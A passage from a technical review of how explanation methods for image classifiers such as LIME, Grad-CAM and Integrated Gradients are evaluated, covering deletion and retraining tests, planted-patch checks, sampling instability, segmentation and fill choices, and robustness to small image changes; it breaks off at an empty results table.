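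This probably skews comparisons between explanations, because it affects some more than others. Deleting scattered pixels leaves a speckled image full of artificial edges, while deleting a compact region leaves one hole. A scattered map could therefore get a good deletion score because deleting its pixels disrupts the image more. LIME, occlusion and RISE have a further advantage, since they compute their attributions from partly hidden images. They may predict the classifier's behaviour on such images well without showing how it handles intact ones.

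**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues' own answer is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three data sets at five levels of damage, training five networks each time, for a total of 1,350 training runs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions for several noisy copies of the image and then averages them, did far better.

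Retraining adds the damaged images to the network's training data, but the test then uses a different network from the one the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their toy example shows why it matters. Each data point has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. They ranked the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Deleting those 12 quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy when it was not retrained, but a retrained model stayed accurate until informative features were deleted too.

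Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly approved a bad ranking, but the trained model did rely on the 12 uninformative features among its 16. All 16 features in their formula share a source of noise, so a least-squares model gives weight to those 12 to subtract the noise from the other four. ROAR measures which features a new model could do without, rather than fidelity to the features that the existing model uses.

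*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that ROAR can also leak information, because the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues. Suppose an explanation method marks birds so precisely that deletion leaves a bird-shaped hole. The retrained network can learn to recognise the outline, so its accuracy stays high and the method scores badly even though its explanation was good. Redundancy has a similar effect, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same evidence is gone.

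*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (Remove and Debias), which uses the original network without retraining it and makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this filling, the ranking of explanation methods was much the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first.

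ROAD doesn't retrain the classifier, so it saves computation and leaves the classifier unchanged. The two correlations show that retraining adds little when the missing pixels are filled in well, but the rankings could still share an error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports such an error, a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. Smooth filling also has the same problem as blurring in deletion, because the classifier may recover a small missing area from its surroundings.

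**Fine-tuning on masked images.** *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the existing network on images with random parts removed. The masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak its content, and one round of fine-tuning works for every explanation method being tested. The test then deletes a random part of the highlighted region, up to the largest share of the image removed during fine-tuning. For example, if that limit is 10% and the image has 10,000 pixels, the test deletes at most 1,000, even when it is set to delete half of a 4,000-pixel highlighted region.

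Zheng and colleagues checked their measure by mixing more and more random noise into an explanation, from none to 100%. A sound measure should rank the noisier versions lower. The table gives the rank correlation for Grad-CAM explanations of a ResNet when the test deletes important pixels. A value of −1 means the correct order, and +1 means the exact reverse.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
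|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to information leakage and possible problems with retraining. All three measures ranked the explanations correctly when the test kept the important pixels and deleted the rest, so the fault lies in the version of the test that deletes the important pixels.

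F-Fidelity did best here, but the check is fairly easy because telling an explanation from a noisier version of itself is simpler than deciding between LIME and Grad-CAM. The image experiments also don't include ROAD. Fine-tuning changes the network, though less than training from scratch does, and it requires access to the network's weights and to training data. Someone who can only query a classifier through a web interface can use only deletion, insertion or ROAD.

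### Planting a known cause

A tester can also create a classifier whose reason for a prediction is known. The usual way is to paste a small patch, such as a coloured square, into some training images and label those images "lion". The trained classifier should then classify almost any image with the patch as a lion and other images normally. If it classifies a photograph of a bus as a lion only when the patch is present, the patch caused the prediction, and a correct explanation should highlight the patch.

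The score is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pixels in both the patch and the highlighted area by the number in either. Suppose the patch has 400 pixels, the explanation highlights 600, and they share 300. The IoU is 300/(400 + 600 − 300) = 0.43. For a superpixel method, the highest possible score depends on the segmentation. If the patch lies inside a superpixel of 800 pixels, the best possible explanation highlights exactly that superpixel and scores only 0.50. The tester must also decide how many superpixels to highlight.

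Zhao and colleagues include this test in their evaluation of BayLIME. Scoring doesn't require deleting parts of the image, so the objection about damaged images doesn't apply to it. A low score is still hard to interpret, because the network may have learned to react to only one corner of the patch. An explanation that highlighted only that corner would then be correct.

A high score is good evidence that a method can find planted patches, but the method may still fail on ordinary images. A trigger is compact and conspicuous and determines the prediction by itself, whereas the evidence for a real lion is spread over the mane, face and background, and some of it is redundant or works only in combination. Occlusion would easily find a trigger by covering it, but it misses redundant evidence, such as the two eyes in the first section's example. The network with the trigger is also not the one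 users want explained.

### Surrogate fit and transparent models

LIME has an internal check, since its surrogate is supposed to reproduce the classifier's outputs. The weighted R-squared measures how well it does so:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's output for perturbed sample i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction, wᵢ is the sample's weight and ȳ is the weighted mean output. R² is 1 when the surrogate fits perfectly and 0 when it does no better than predicting the mean. In the three-superpixel example, the surrogate's predictions were each off by 0.025. With equal weights, R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.3675, or about 0.99.

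A low R² is a warning that no linear formula describes the classifier well over these samples. A high R² is weaker evidence that one does, particularly when the tester computes it on the samples used for the fit. With 60 superpixels and 100 samples, an unpenalised regression with equal weights has an expected R² of 60/99, or about 0.61, even if the outputs are pure noise. With 1,000 samples, this falls to 0.06. Computing R² on fresh masks removes this inflation.

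Even when computed on fresh masks, R² measures the surrogate's fit only on the altered images that LIME makes. The surrogate can fit those images perfectly and still miss the classifier's reliance on a region that barely changes when LIME hides it, such as the plain blue sky in the first section. R² also does not help compare LIME with Grad-CAM, which has no surrogate.

Simple models offer a more direct comparison because their weights are known. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, whose tabular experiments appeared in the previous section, used logistic regression and naive Bayes. The probability from a logistic regression is not a sum of separate contributions, but its log odds are:

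log[P/(1 − P)] = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The true score of feature m is then wₘxₘ. For instance, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 1 and 3, the features contribute 2 and −3. Naive Bayes log odds also split into one term per feature. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) to the log odds and compared the resulting explanations with these scores. The explanations' accuracy varied widely between data sets and individual data points, and their rank correlation with the true scores was sometimes close to zero or negative.

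Such failures count seriously against a method, because a linear formula is the easiest thing for LIME to describe. But even here, the "true" score depends on a convention. If the second input averages 3, shifting the data so that it averages zero changes its contribution at the average from −3 to 0, even though adjusting the intercept keeps every prediction the same. This may be why Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that preprocessing had a large effect, especially for logistic regression. A method that passes this test has shown it can recover separate, additive effects, but deep image classifiers also combine evidence from many regions.

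### Do the rankings hold across classifiers?

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 explanation methods on three networks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional; ViT-Base, a transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to the others; and CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions. The researchers used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical image data sets from the MedMNIST collection, and scored the methods only on correctly classified images. They did not test LIME, and occlusion was the only method they tested that works by queries alone.

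The table gives the ImageNet results for eight of the methods, with insertion AUC first and deletion AUC second. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the method in the third row averages Integrated Gradients (IG) in the same way. Guided IG chooses its path from the baseline according to the size of the gradients. Random-direction IG follows random paths and serves as a lower bound.

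| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 / 0.083 | 0.406 / 0.142 | 0.360 / 0.067 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.501 / 0.058 | 0.493 / 0.150 | 0.397 / 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 / 0.038 | 0.390 / 0.068 | 0.307 / 0.065 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 / 0.073 | 0.354 / 0.192 | 0.289 / 0.145 |
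| Plain gradient | 0.187 / 0.086 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| Random-direction IG | 0.149 / 0.082 | 0.240 / 0.169 | 0.165 / 0.106 |

Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the ranking of explanation methods depends on the architecture. Averaged over six measures and all types of image, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad was near the bottom on ViT-Base.

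The ImageNet figures for fidelity alone are more consistent across networks than this suggests. The rank correlation between two networks, calculated over all 11 methods, is 0.80 to 0.94 for insertion and 0.41 to 0.71 for deletion. The rankings differ more between the two tests than between networks. On ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the tests is about −0.15, and Grad-CAM has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and blurry, which fits the suspicion that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours scattered ones.

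The overall ranks should also be treated with caution. One of the six measures, sensitivity to small changes in the image, doesn't test fidelity. Two others, one based on the classifier's confidence and one on whether its answer is correct, have identical values throughout the ImageNet table in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. This looks like an error, and it means one set of numbers is counted twice. The ImageNet ranks also differ between the main paper and the supplement. SmoothGrad on CLIP is first in the main paper, with an average rank of 2.83, but fifth in the supplement, with 5.50.

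Infidelity scores differed little between methods, ranging from 0.075 to 0.090 on ResNet-50. One reason may be that Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. In the three-superpixel example, this would raise LIME's value for region a, and therefore the predicted fall from hiding a, from 0.55 to 1, while the actual fall would stay at 0.60.

Switching from photographs to medical images changed the ranking of methods more than switching networks did on ImageNet. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 had the lowest insertion score, 0.099. Random-direction IG, a control intended as the lower bound, came second with 0.214. It beat nine of the ten methods it was supposed to lose to, so the test probably does not separate good explanations from bad ones on these images.

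## Why can the same image get a different explanation on a second run?

Two LIME runs on the same image usually give different explanations because each draws its own random masks. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 samples, a run covers about one in 10¹⁵ of the possible masks. Its coefficients are therefore estimates of the values LIME would get by querying the classifier on every mask.

### The explanation that LIME converges to

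As the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what those values are on images when the surrogate has no ridge penalty. The coefficient of superpixel j converges to

βⱼ = [c₁E(wf) + c₂E(wzⱼf) + c₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E(wzₖf)] / c₀

Here f is the classifier's output for a mask, w is the mask's weight, zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if not, and E is the average over all masks. The four constants depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width. As the kernel gets wider, every weight approaches 1 and c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₀ approach −1/2, 1, 0 and 1/4. The limit then simplifies to

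βⱼ = 2(E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f])

This is twice the difference between the mean output with the region visible and the overall mean output. For region a of the three-superpixel image in the first section, it gives 2(0.75 − 0.475) = 0.55, the same coefficient as before.

Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that a run with enough samples will almost certainly come close to this limit, but their proof requires too many samples to be a practical guide. The number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow.

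### How far a single run strays from the limit

A rough estimate of the error is more useful. The classifier's output for sample i is the limiting surrogate's prediction plus a residual rᵢ. The residual is the part that a linear formula can't reproduce, such as the joint effect of two regions. The same mask always gives the same residual, so the residual acts as noise only because each run draws different masks.

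Suppose for now that all samples have about the same weight, and call the variance of the residuals v. Each superpixel is visible with probability one half, so about N/2 of the N samples show it and the rest hide it. Once the regression has accounted for the other superpixels, the superpixel's coefficient is the mean output of the samples that show it minus the mean output of those that hide it. Each mean has a variance of v/(N/2) = 2v/N. The two groups contain different samples, so the coefficient's variance is the sum of the two, 4v/N.

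With weights, let π be the average weight (not the circle constant) and let s² be the weighted residual variance, (1/N)Σwᵢrᵢ². Then s²/π is the weighted average of the squared residuals, which takes the place of v:

Var(β̂ⱼ) ≈ 4s² / (πN)

Garreau and Mardaoui invert a matrix to find the limit, and the inverse gives the same factor of 4. For a wide kernel, its diagonal entries approach 4 and the entries linking two different superpixels approach 0, so the errors in two coefficients are roughly independent.

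In an example with s² = 0.02 and π = 0.5, the surrogate typically misses the classifier's output by 0.2. Two superpixels have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.07. With 100 samples, each estimated coefficient has a variance of 0.08/50 = 0.0016 and a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √0.0032, or about 0.057. The true gap of 0.03 is only 0.53 of these standard deviations, so the superpixels swap rank in about 30% of runs. With 1,000 samples, the gap is 1.68 standard deviations and they swap in about 5% of runs. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for true coefficients 0.01 apart.

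| Samples | Standard deviation of a coefficient | Swaps, gap of 0.03 | Swaps, gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 30% | 43% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 12% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 5% | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 0.04% | 13% |

An explanation can reliably identify the top superpixel but rank the fifth and sixth almost at random. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, found this pattern when they ran LIME 100 times on a small photograph with eight superpixels. One superpixel clearly had the highest average coefficient and another the lowest, but the order of the other six was unclear. Agreement between runs rose when each run used more samples, but not when they only added more runs, because extra runs give a better estimate of the noise without reducing it in each run.

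The formula also explains why some images have stable explanations with few samples. If the classifier's output were exactly linear in the masks, the residuals would be zero, and every run with enough samples to solve the regression would give the same explanation, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. The three-superpixel example is nearly linear. Its surrogate is off by 0.025 everywhere, so a coefficient has a standard deviation of only 0.005 at 100 samples. The coefficients of regions a and b differ by 0.30, so their order would almost never change between runs.

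The estimate is too optimistic when there are nearly as many superpixels as samples. An unpenalised regression of 100 samples on 60 superpixels leaves fewer than 40 residual degrees of freedom, which makes the variance about 2.6 times as large and raises the swap rate in the example from 30% to 37%. With 1,000 samples, the variance increases by only about 7%. The ridge penalty reduces this added variance, but it also pulls the coefficients towards zero.

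### Kernel width and the ridge penalty

The formula assumes that the samples have similar weights. A narrow kernel breaks that assumption by giving nearly all the weight to a few samples close to the original image. This reduces the effective number of samples, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which should replace N in the formula. Putting in only the smaller average weight doesn't reveal the problem, because s² shrinks along with π.

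The ridge penalty causes a separate problem by multiplying each coefficient by roughly πN/(πN + 4λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. When the weights are tiny, πN is much smaller than 4λ, so the surrogate's coefficients are close to zero whatever the classifier does. The table shows both effects for 60 superpixels, 1,000 samples, LIME's default cosine distance and λ = 1.

| Kernel width | Average weight | Effective samples | Share of the coefficient that remains |
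|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | about 960 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | about 380 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.00003 | under 20 | under 1% |

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute LIME's instability to this combination of small weights and a penalty. With the Euclidean distance they used, a sample with h hidden superpixels has weight exp(−h/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. At σ = 0.25, the weight is about 10⁻⁷ for a sample that hides one superpixel and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for one that hides 10 of 20. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the lists of the top 20 superpixels from two LIME runs at this width had an overlap of only about 0.4 (the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one), even with more than 2,000 samples per run. The surrogate's R² was close to zero, as expected if its coefficients were also nearly zero.

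Tan and colleagues then removed the weights and the penalty one at a time. At narrow widths, removing the weights made LIME clearly more stable, while removing the penalty helped only a little, because a regression based on a handful of samples is unstable anyway. The lack of effective samples therefore seems to matter more than the penalty. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

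This diagnosis seems to conflict with that of Garreau and Mardaoui, who ignore the penalty as negligible, but the two analyses assume different distance measures. A width of 0.25 is extremely narrow with Euclidean distance but fairly wide with cosine distance, where a sample that hides half the superpixels still has a weight of 0.50. Each analysis is right for the distance it assumes, and a user who changes LIME's distance setting without changing the width can move from one situation to the other. The overlap of 0.4 is therefore a poor guide to how LIME behaves with its default settings.

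A very wide kernel also has a drawback, since it changes the explanation the method converges to as samples increase, as well as the noise between runs. It gives more weight to images with many regions missing, which may be poor evidence of how the classifier treats the intact image.

### The choice of superpixels

Segmentation can vary between runs because the quickshift algorithm has its own random seed. Tan and colleagues fixed that seed so that repeated runs on one image used identical superpixels. But segmentation affects stability even when the superpixels stay the same.

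If the software splits a region with a coefficient of 0.10 into two parts, each may get about 0.05, and the gaps between neighbouring ranks shrink in proportion. The noise in each coefficient doesn't shrink, so when a gap halves, LIME needs four times as many samples to keep the same swap rate. More superpixels also mean more coefficients to estimate from the same samples.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested this on scanned documents. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. The standard segmentations were Quickshift and SLIC, another algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. The alternatives were boxes around the text that character-recognition software had found, a regular grid, and boxes combined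 with a grid over the rest of the page. The team ran LIME with black fill for hidden regions, Euclidean distance, a kernel width of 1 and no ridge penalty, and varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000.

The table gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs, the surrogate's R², and the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Higher is better except for deletion.

| Segmentation | Rank correlation | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
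|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and background as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
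| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The table supports the explanation that fewer regions make LIME more stable. This is simpler than Telnoff and colleagues' conclusion that stability depends strongly on how well the regions match the structure of the document. The most consistent segmentation was the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores what is on the page, and consistency fell steadily as the grid around the text boxes became finer. Telnoff and colleagues also found that images with more segments needed more samples before their explanations became stable.

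Part of the difference may also come from rank correlation, which is sensitive to the random order of unimportant regions. A page with hundreds of segments probably has many more unimportant regions than a page with 16.

Matching the regions to the document's structure matters more for what the explanation can reveal. Many RVL-CDIP scans carry identification codes that indicate their category, and earlier studies had shown that classifiers exploit them. In a check of 60 documents, the text-box version of LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15. The SLIC version ranked the code among its top five regions in only five of those 15, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the background around it.

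The comparison shows that taking more samples may not reveal a cause that the superpixels blur. A coarse grid could have the same weakness as SLIC, even if its explanations are stable. Because the comparison uses the text-box explanations as its reference, it doesn't prove that the code determined all 15 predictions.

### The content of the hidden regions

The fill for hidden regions changes the limit too. For a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient of a superpixel is

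βⱼ = Σ (pixel's weight) × (pixel's value − replacement value)

with the sum taken over the pixels in the superpixel. Suppose it has four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and the classifier gives each a weight of 0.1. With black as the replacement, the coefficient is 0.32. With white it is −0.08. With LIME's default, the mean colour of the superpixel, it is exactly 0, although the classifier depends on all four pixels. None of these values depends on the kernel width, and taking more samples won't make them agree.

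*LIMEtree* (2020) points out two ways LIME's default fill leaves evidence in the image. Small superpixels tend to be uniform in colour, like the blue sky in the first section, so filling them in changes little. And where superpixels follow an object's outline, neighbouring regions still have slightly different colours after the fill, so the outline remains visible.

Tan and colleagues compared LIME's explanations across six fills (black, white, red, blue, yellow and the superpixel's mean). The average overlap between the lists of top superpixels stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Some of that disagreement is presumably sampling noise, since two runs with the same fill don't match perfectly either.

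Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried to avoid flat colours in *Inpainting Insights*. Their method, LILI, uses LaMa, a neural network that completes damaged pictures, to fill the hidden regions with plausible content. LILI can also widen each hidden region by a few pixels. Without this margin, LaMa sometimes rebuilt the object from traces at the border, as it did with a group of rose hips that the mask didn't fully cover. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, but LIME didn't with any of eight flat-colour fills.

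Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times, using the same superpixels but new masks each time. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all ten rankings are identical. They included LIME-G, an earlier method that uses an older inpainting network, in the comparison. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activations on altered and real photographs and is lower when the activations are more alike.

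| Method | Fill | Mean W | Standard deviation of W | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour | 0.889 | 0.080 | 30.5 |
| LILI | LaMa | 0.852 | 0.109 | 6.7 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 0.723 | 0.184 | 56.5 |

The W values correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.88, 0.84 and 0.69 between two runs. They cover only the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients and leave out the many unimportant regions, where most rank changes would occur. Even so, they suggest that LIME with its default settings is much more consistent about its main regions than the overlap of 0.4 at a narrow Euclidean kernel would imply.

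Inpainting made LIME less stable, and Lindl and colleagues suggest a reason that fits the variance formula. A flat-colour fill always replaces a given superpixel with the same colour, but an inpainting network works from whatever remains visible, so its fill depends on which other regions are missing. A linear surrogate can't represent this dependence, so the residuals grow. The widened masks also overlap their neighbours, which adds more joint effects.

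LILI is slightly less stable than LIME, which may be acceptable if its explanations are more accurate. Lindl and colleagues tested accuracy by cropping each image to its highlighted area and checking whether the classifier still recognised the object. A smaller crop and a higher class probability both lower the score, and lower is better. LILI averaged −1.73 with the same five-pixel margin as in the stability test, against −1.63 for LIME. The improvement is small compared with the variation between images, since the middle half of LILI's scores spanned about 1.2. The crop is also rectangular, so it may include much that the explanation didn't highlight.

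### Remedies without a Bayesian model

The simplest remedy is to take more samples, but halving the standard deviation requires four times as many queries. Averaging ten runs of 100 samples uses as many queries as one run of 1,000 and usually gives a slightly worse result, because each small regression is unstable.

DLIME, by Zafar and Khan, removes the randomness, so two runs on the same input give identical results. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the training data into clusters, finds the cluster that the input's nearest neighbours belong to, and fits a linear model to the data points in that cluster.

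DLIME needs the training data, and the nearest real examples may be far from the input, so the linear model may describe the classifier poorly there. This is a serious problem for photographs because DLIME works with raw features, and the same pixel may show sky in one picture and fur in the next. DLIME's explanations are perfectly consistent because every run uses the same neighbours, but this also hides the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of them.

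S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang, keeps the random sampling but uses a hypothesis test to determine how many samples are needed. Sampling continues until the gap between competing features is large compared with its standard error. In the earlier example, reducing the swap rate to 5% takes about 960 samples for a gap of 0.03 and about 8,700 for a gap of 0.01. This adds queries only where the ranking is in doubt, but the total is hard to predict, and Tan and colleagues report that the method can add substantially to the computing time. If two superpixels are equally important, no number of samples will separate them, so the procedure needs a maximum sample size.

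GLIME changes which masks LIME draws. GLIME-Binomial builds LIME's weights into the sampling probabilities, showing each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and giving every sample a weight of 1. With the penalty rescaled to match, it converges to the same explanation as LIME with Euclidean distance, but it avoids using queries on images that LIME would give almost no weight.

Tan and colleagues say that this makes convergence exponentially faster. Their theorems give a sufficient number of samples for each method, and LIME's number grows much faster with the number of superpixels. But a sufficient number may be far more than necessary, so comparing the two doesn't prove how many samples LIME needs. The experiments are better evidence, although they need careful reading. The table shows how much the top 20 superpixels overlap between repeated runs with 1,024 samples, next to the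 probability that GLIME-Binomial hides a given superpixel, calculated from the formula above. GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions.

| Kernel width σ | Chance of hiding a superpixel | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect 0.998 comes from a setting in which GLIME-Binomial almost never hides anything. Even with about 61,000 draws per run (60 superpixels times 1,024 samples), more than 99% of runs would consist entirely of copies of the original image. Such a run can't show which regions matter, and its explanation is stable for the same reason that a constant one is. At a width of 0.5, each sample hides about one superpixel on average, so the overlap of 0.772 is more meaningful. It corresponds to about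 17 shared superpixels out of 20. But samples that hide one region at a time have the same weakness as occlusion when the evidence is redundant.

GLIME-Gauss is stable at every width and needs no fill colour. But its attributions describe how the classifier's output responds to noise around the image, much as SmoothGrad's do, rather than how the output would change if a region were removed.

Before fitting the final surrogate, SLICE (CVPR 2024) removes superpixels whose coefficients are positive in some runs and negative in others. It also hides regions with a blur whose strength it adapts to the image. Removing a superpixel makes sense when its true effect is close to zero. But a superpixel that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can also have a coefficient near zero, and the final explanation would then omit something the classifier uses. SLICE also has to fit several surrogates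 first to find the unstable signs.

SCLIME, a newer variant described in *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* (2025), replaces superpixels with meaningful concepts. It extracts these concepts from images without needing labelled examples of them, then hides concepts instead of patches of similar colour. It also uses rejection sampling, which draws candidates at random and keeps only some of them, to concentrate the samples near the original image. GLIME changes its sampling probabilities for the same purpose. The paper reports that SCLIME beat LIME on every measure of fidelity, stability and comprehensibility that it tested. However, SCLIME's explanations depend on the extracted concepts, so they could miss a cause that matches none of them, just as explanations based on SLIC's superpixels missed the identification codes.

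## How much do explanations change when the image changes slightly?

A small change to the image can change the explanation even if the method uses no random sampling. Researchers first measured how much the explanation can change, and later estimated how often it changes that much.

### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran one of the first systematic tests in 2018. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and explained its predictions with seven methods: LIME, SHAP, occlusion, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. For each of 100 digits, they searched for the altered copy with the largest local Lipschitz ratio, changing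 no pixel by more than 0.1.

Small changes to the image altered the explanations from all seven methods, LIME's the most. The search tried far fewer altered images for LIME and SHAP than for the other methods, which makes those two look more stable than they are. But the measurements also include LIME's run-to-run noise, which makes LIME look less stable than it is.

Random masks can't explain all of the changes in the maps. In a separate demonstration, adding ordinary random noise to one digit dramatically changed both occlusion's map and LIME's, although the class probability hardly moved. Occlusion always gives the same map for the same image, so the noise in the image must have caused the change in its map.

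They also tried a ResNet on full-size ImageNet photographs, but the search took so much computation that they could test only a few. When they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff, it looked the same as the original and the class probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the plain gradient's map looked very different. Both maps may be correct, since a gradient can change abruptly where the output doesn't. Because the researchers searched for this example, it shows that such changes exist but not how often a user would meet one.

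### Shifted and stuck explanations

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimates both the worst change in an explanation and its probability. Its two algorithms need only the altered image, the classifier's output and the resulting explanation, so they work for LIME as well as for gradient methods.

"Evaluating the Robustness of Local Explanations for Image Classifiers" counts two kinds of failure, which can be called shifted and stuck explanations. A shifted explanation changes a lot even though the predicted class stays the same, while a stuck explanation stays much the same even though the predicted class changes. Stuck explanations could help an attacker, because a user who sees the usual region highlighted has less reason to suspect that someone has tampered with the image.

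The test uses the Pearson correlation r between the old and new maps to define failure. The two maps are inconsistent if r is below 0.4 and consistent if it is above 0.6. Values in between count as neither. The cut-offs come from a rule of thumb for interpreting correlations, and users can set their own. Huang and colleagues also tried mean squared error and structural similarity (SSIM), and found that correlation matched the visible differences best and SSIM worst.

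A stuck explanation, one that stays the same when the prediction changes, can still be correct. If a small change to the image makes a classifier confuse two breeds of dog, the classifier may be relying on the dog's face for both predictions, so the correct explanation would hardly change. A shifted explanation, one that changes when the prediction doesn't, can also be correct if the classifier's reasons have changed. The counts of stuck and shifted explanations are therefore warnings about the classifier and the explanation method together.

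### Searching for the worst change

To find the worst case, Huang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many rounds. It starts with 1,000 randomly altered copies of the image, all within a fixed distance of the original. In each round, it scores every copy and picks parents at random, favoring those with better scores. It swaps a random half of the pixel values between two parents to make two children, then randomly changes some of the children's pixels while keeping each child within the fixed distance. After 500 rounds, it has computed about 500,000 explanations for one image.

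The score, or fitness, depends on the kind of failure. Both versions use the margin J, which is the highest probability of any other class minus the probability of the original class. If the classifier gives "lion" 0.90 and "cheetah" 0.04, J is −0.86, and the prediction changes when J reaches zero. For shifted explanations the fitness is

F = I / r

where I is 1 if the prediction is unchanged and −1 if it has changed. A copy with the same prediction and a correlation of 0.50 scores 2, and one with 0.25 scores 4. A copy with a correlation of 0.10 but a new prediction scores −10, so it is unlikely to have descendants. Because the formula divides by r, the best possible score is at a correlation near zero. The search therefore doesn't aim for a map that reverses the original one, although a reversal might mislead a user even more.

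The search for stuck explanations has two stages because small changes to an image rarely alter a well-trained network's prediction. At first the fitness is J, which favours copies that are close to being misclassified. Once more than half of the population is misclassified, the fitness becomes −I × r, which equals r for misclassified copies and −r for the others. The search then favours misclassified copies whose maps resemble the original's.

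Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm against plain random sampling, giving each method 500,000 samples. The table shows averages over 100 images for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (photographs of faces).

| Data set | Max-sensitivity, random | Max-sensitivity, genetic | Lipschitz, random | Lipschitz, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
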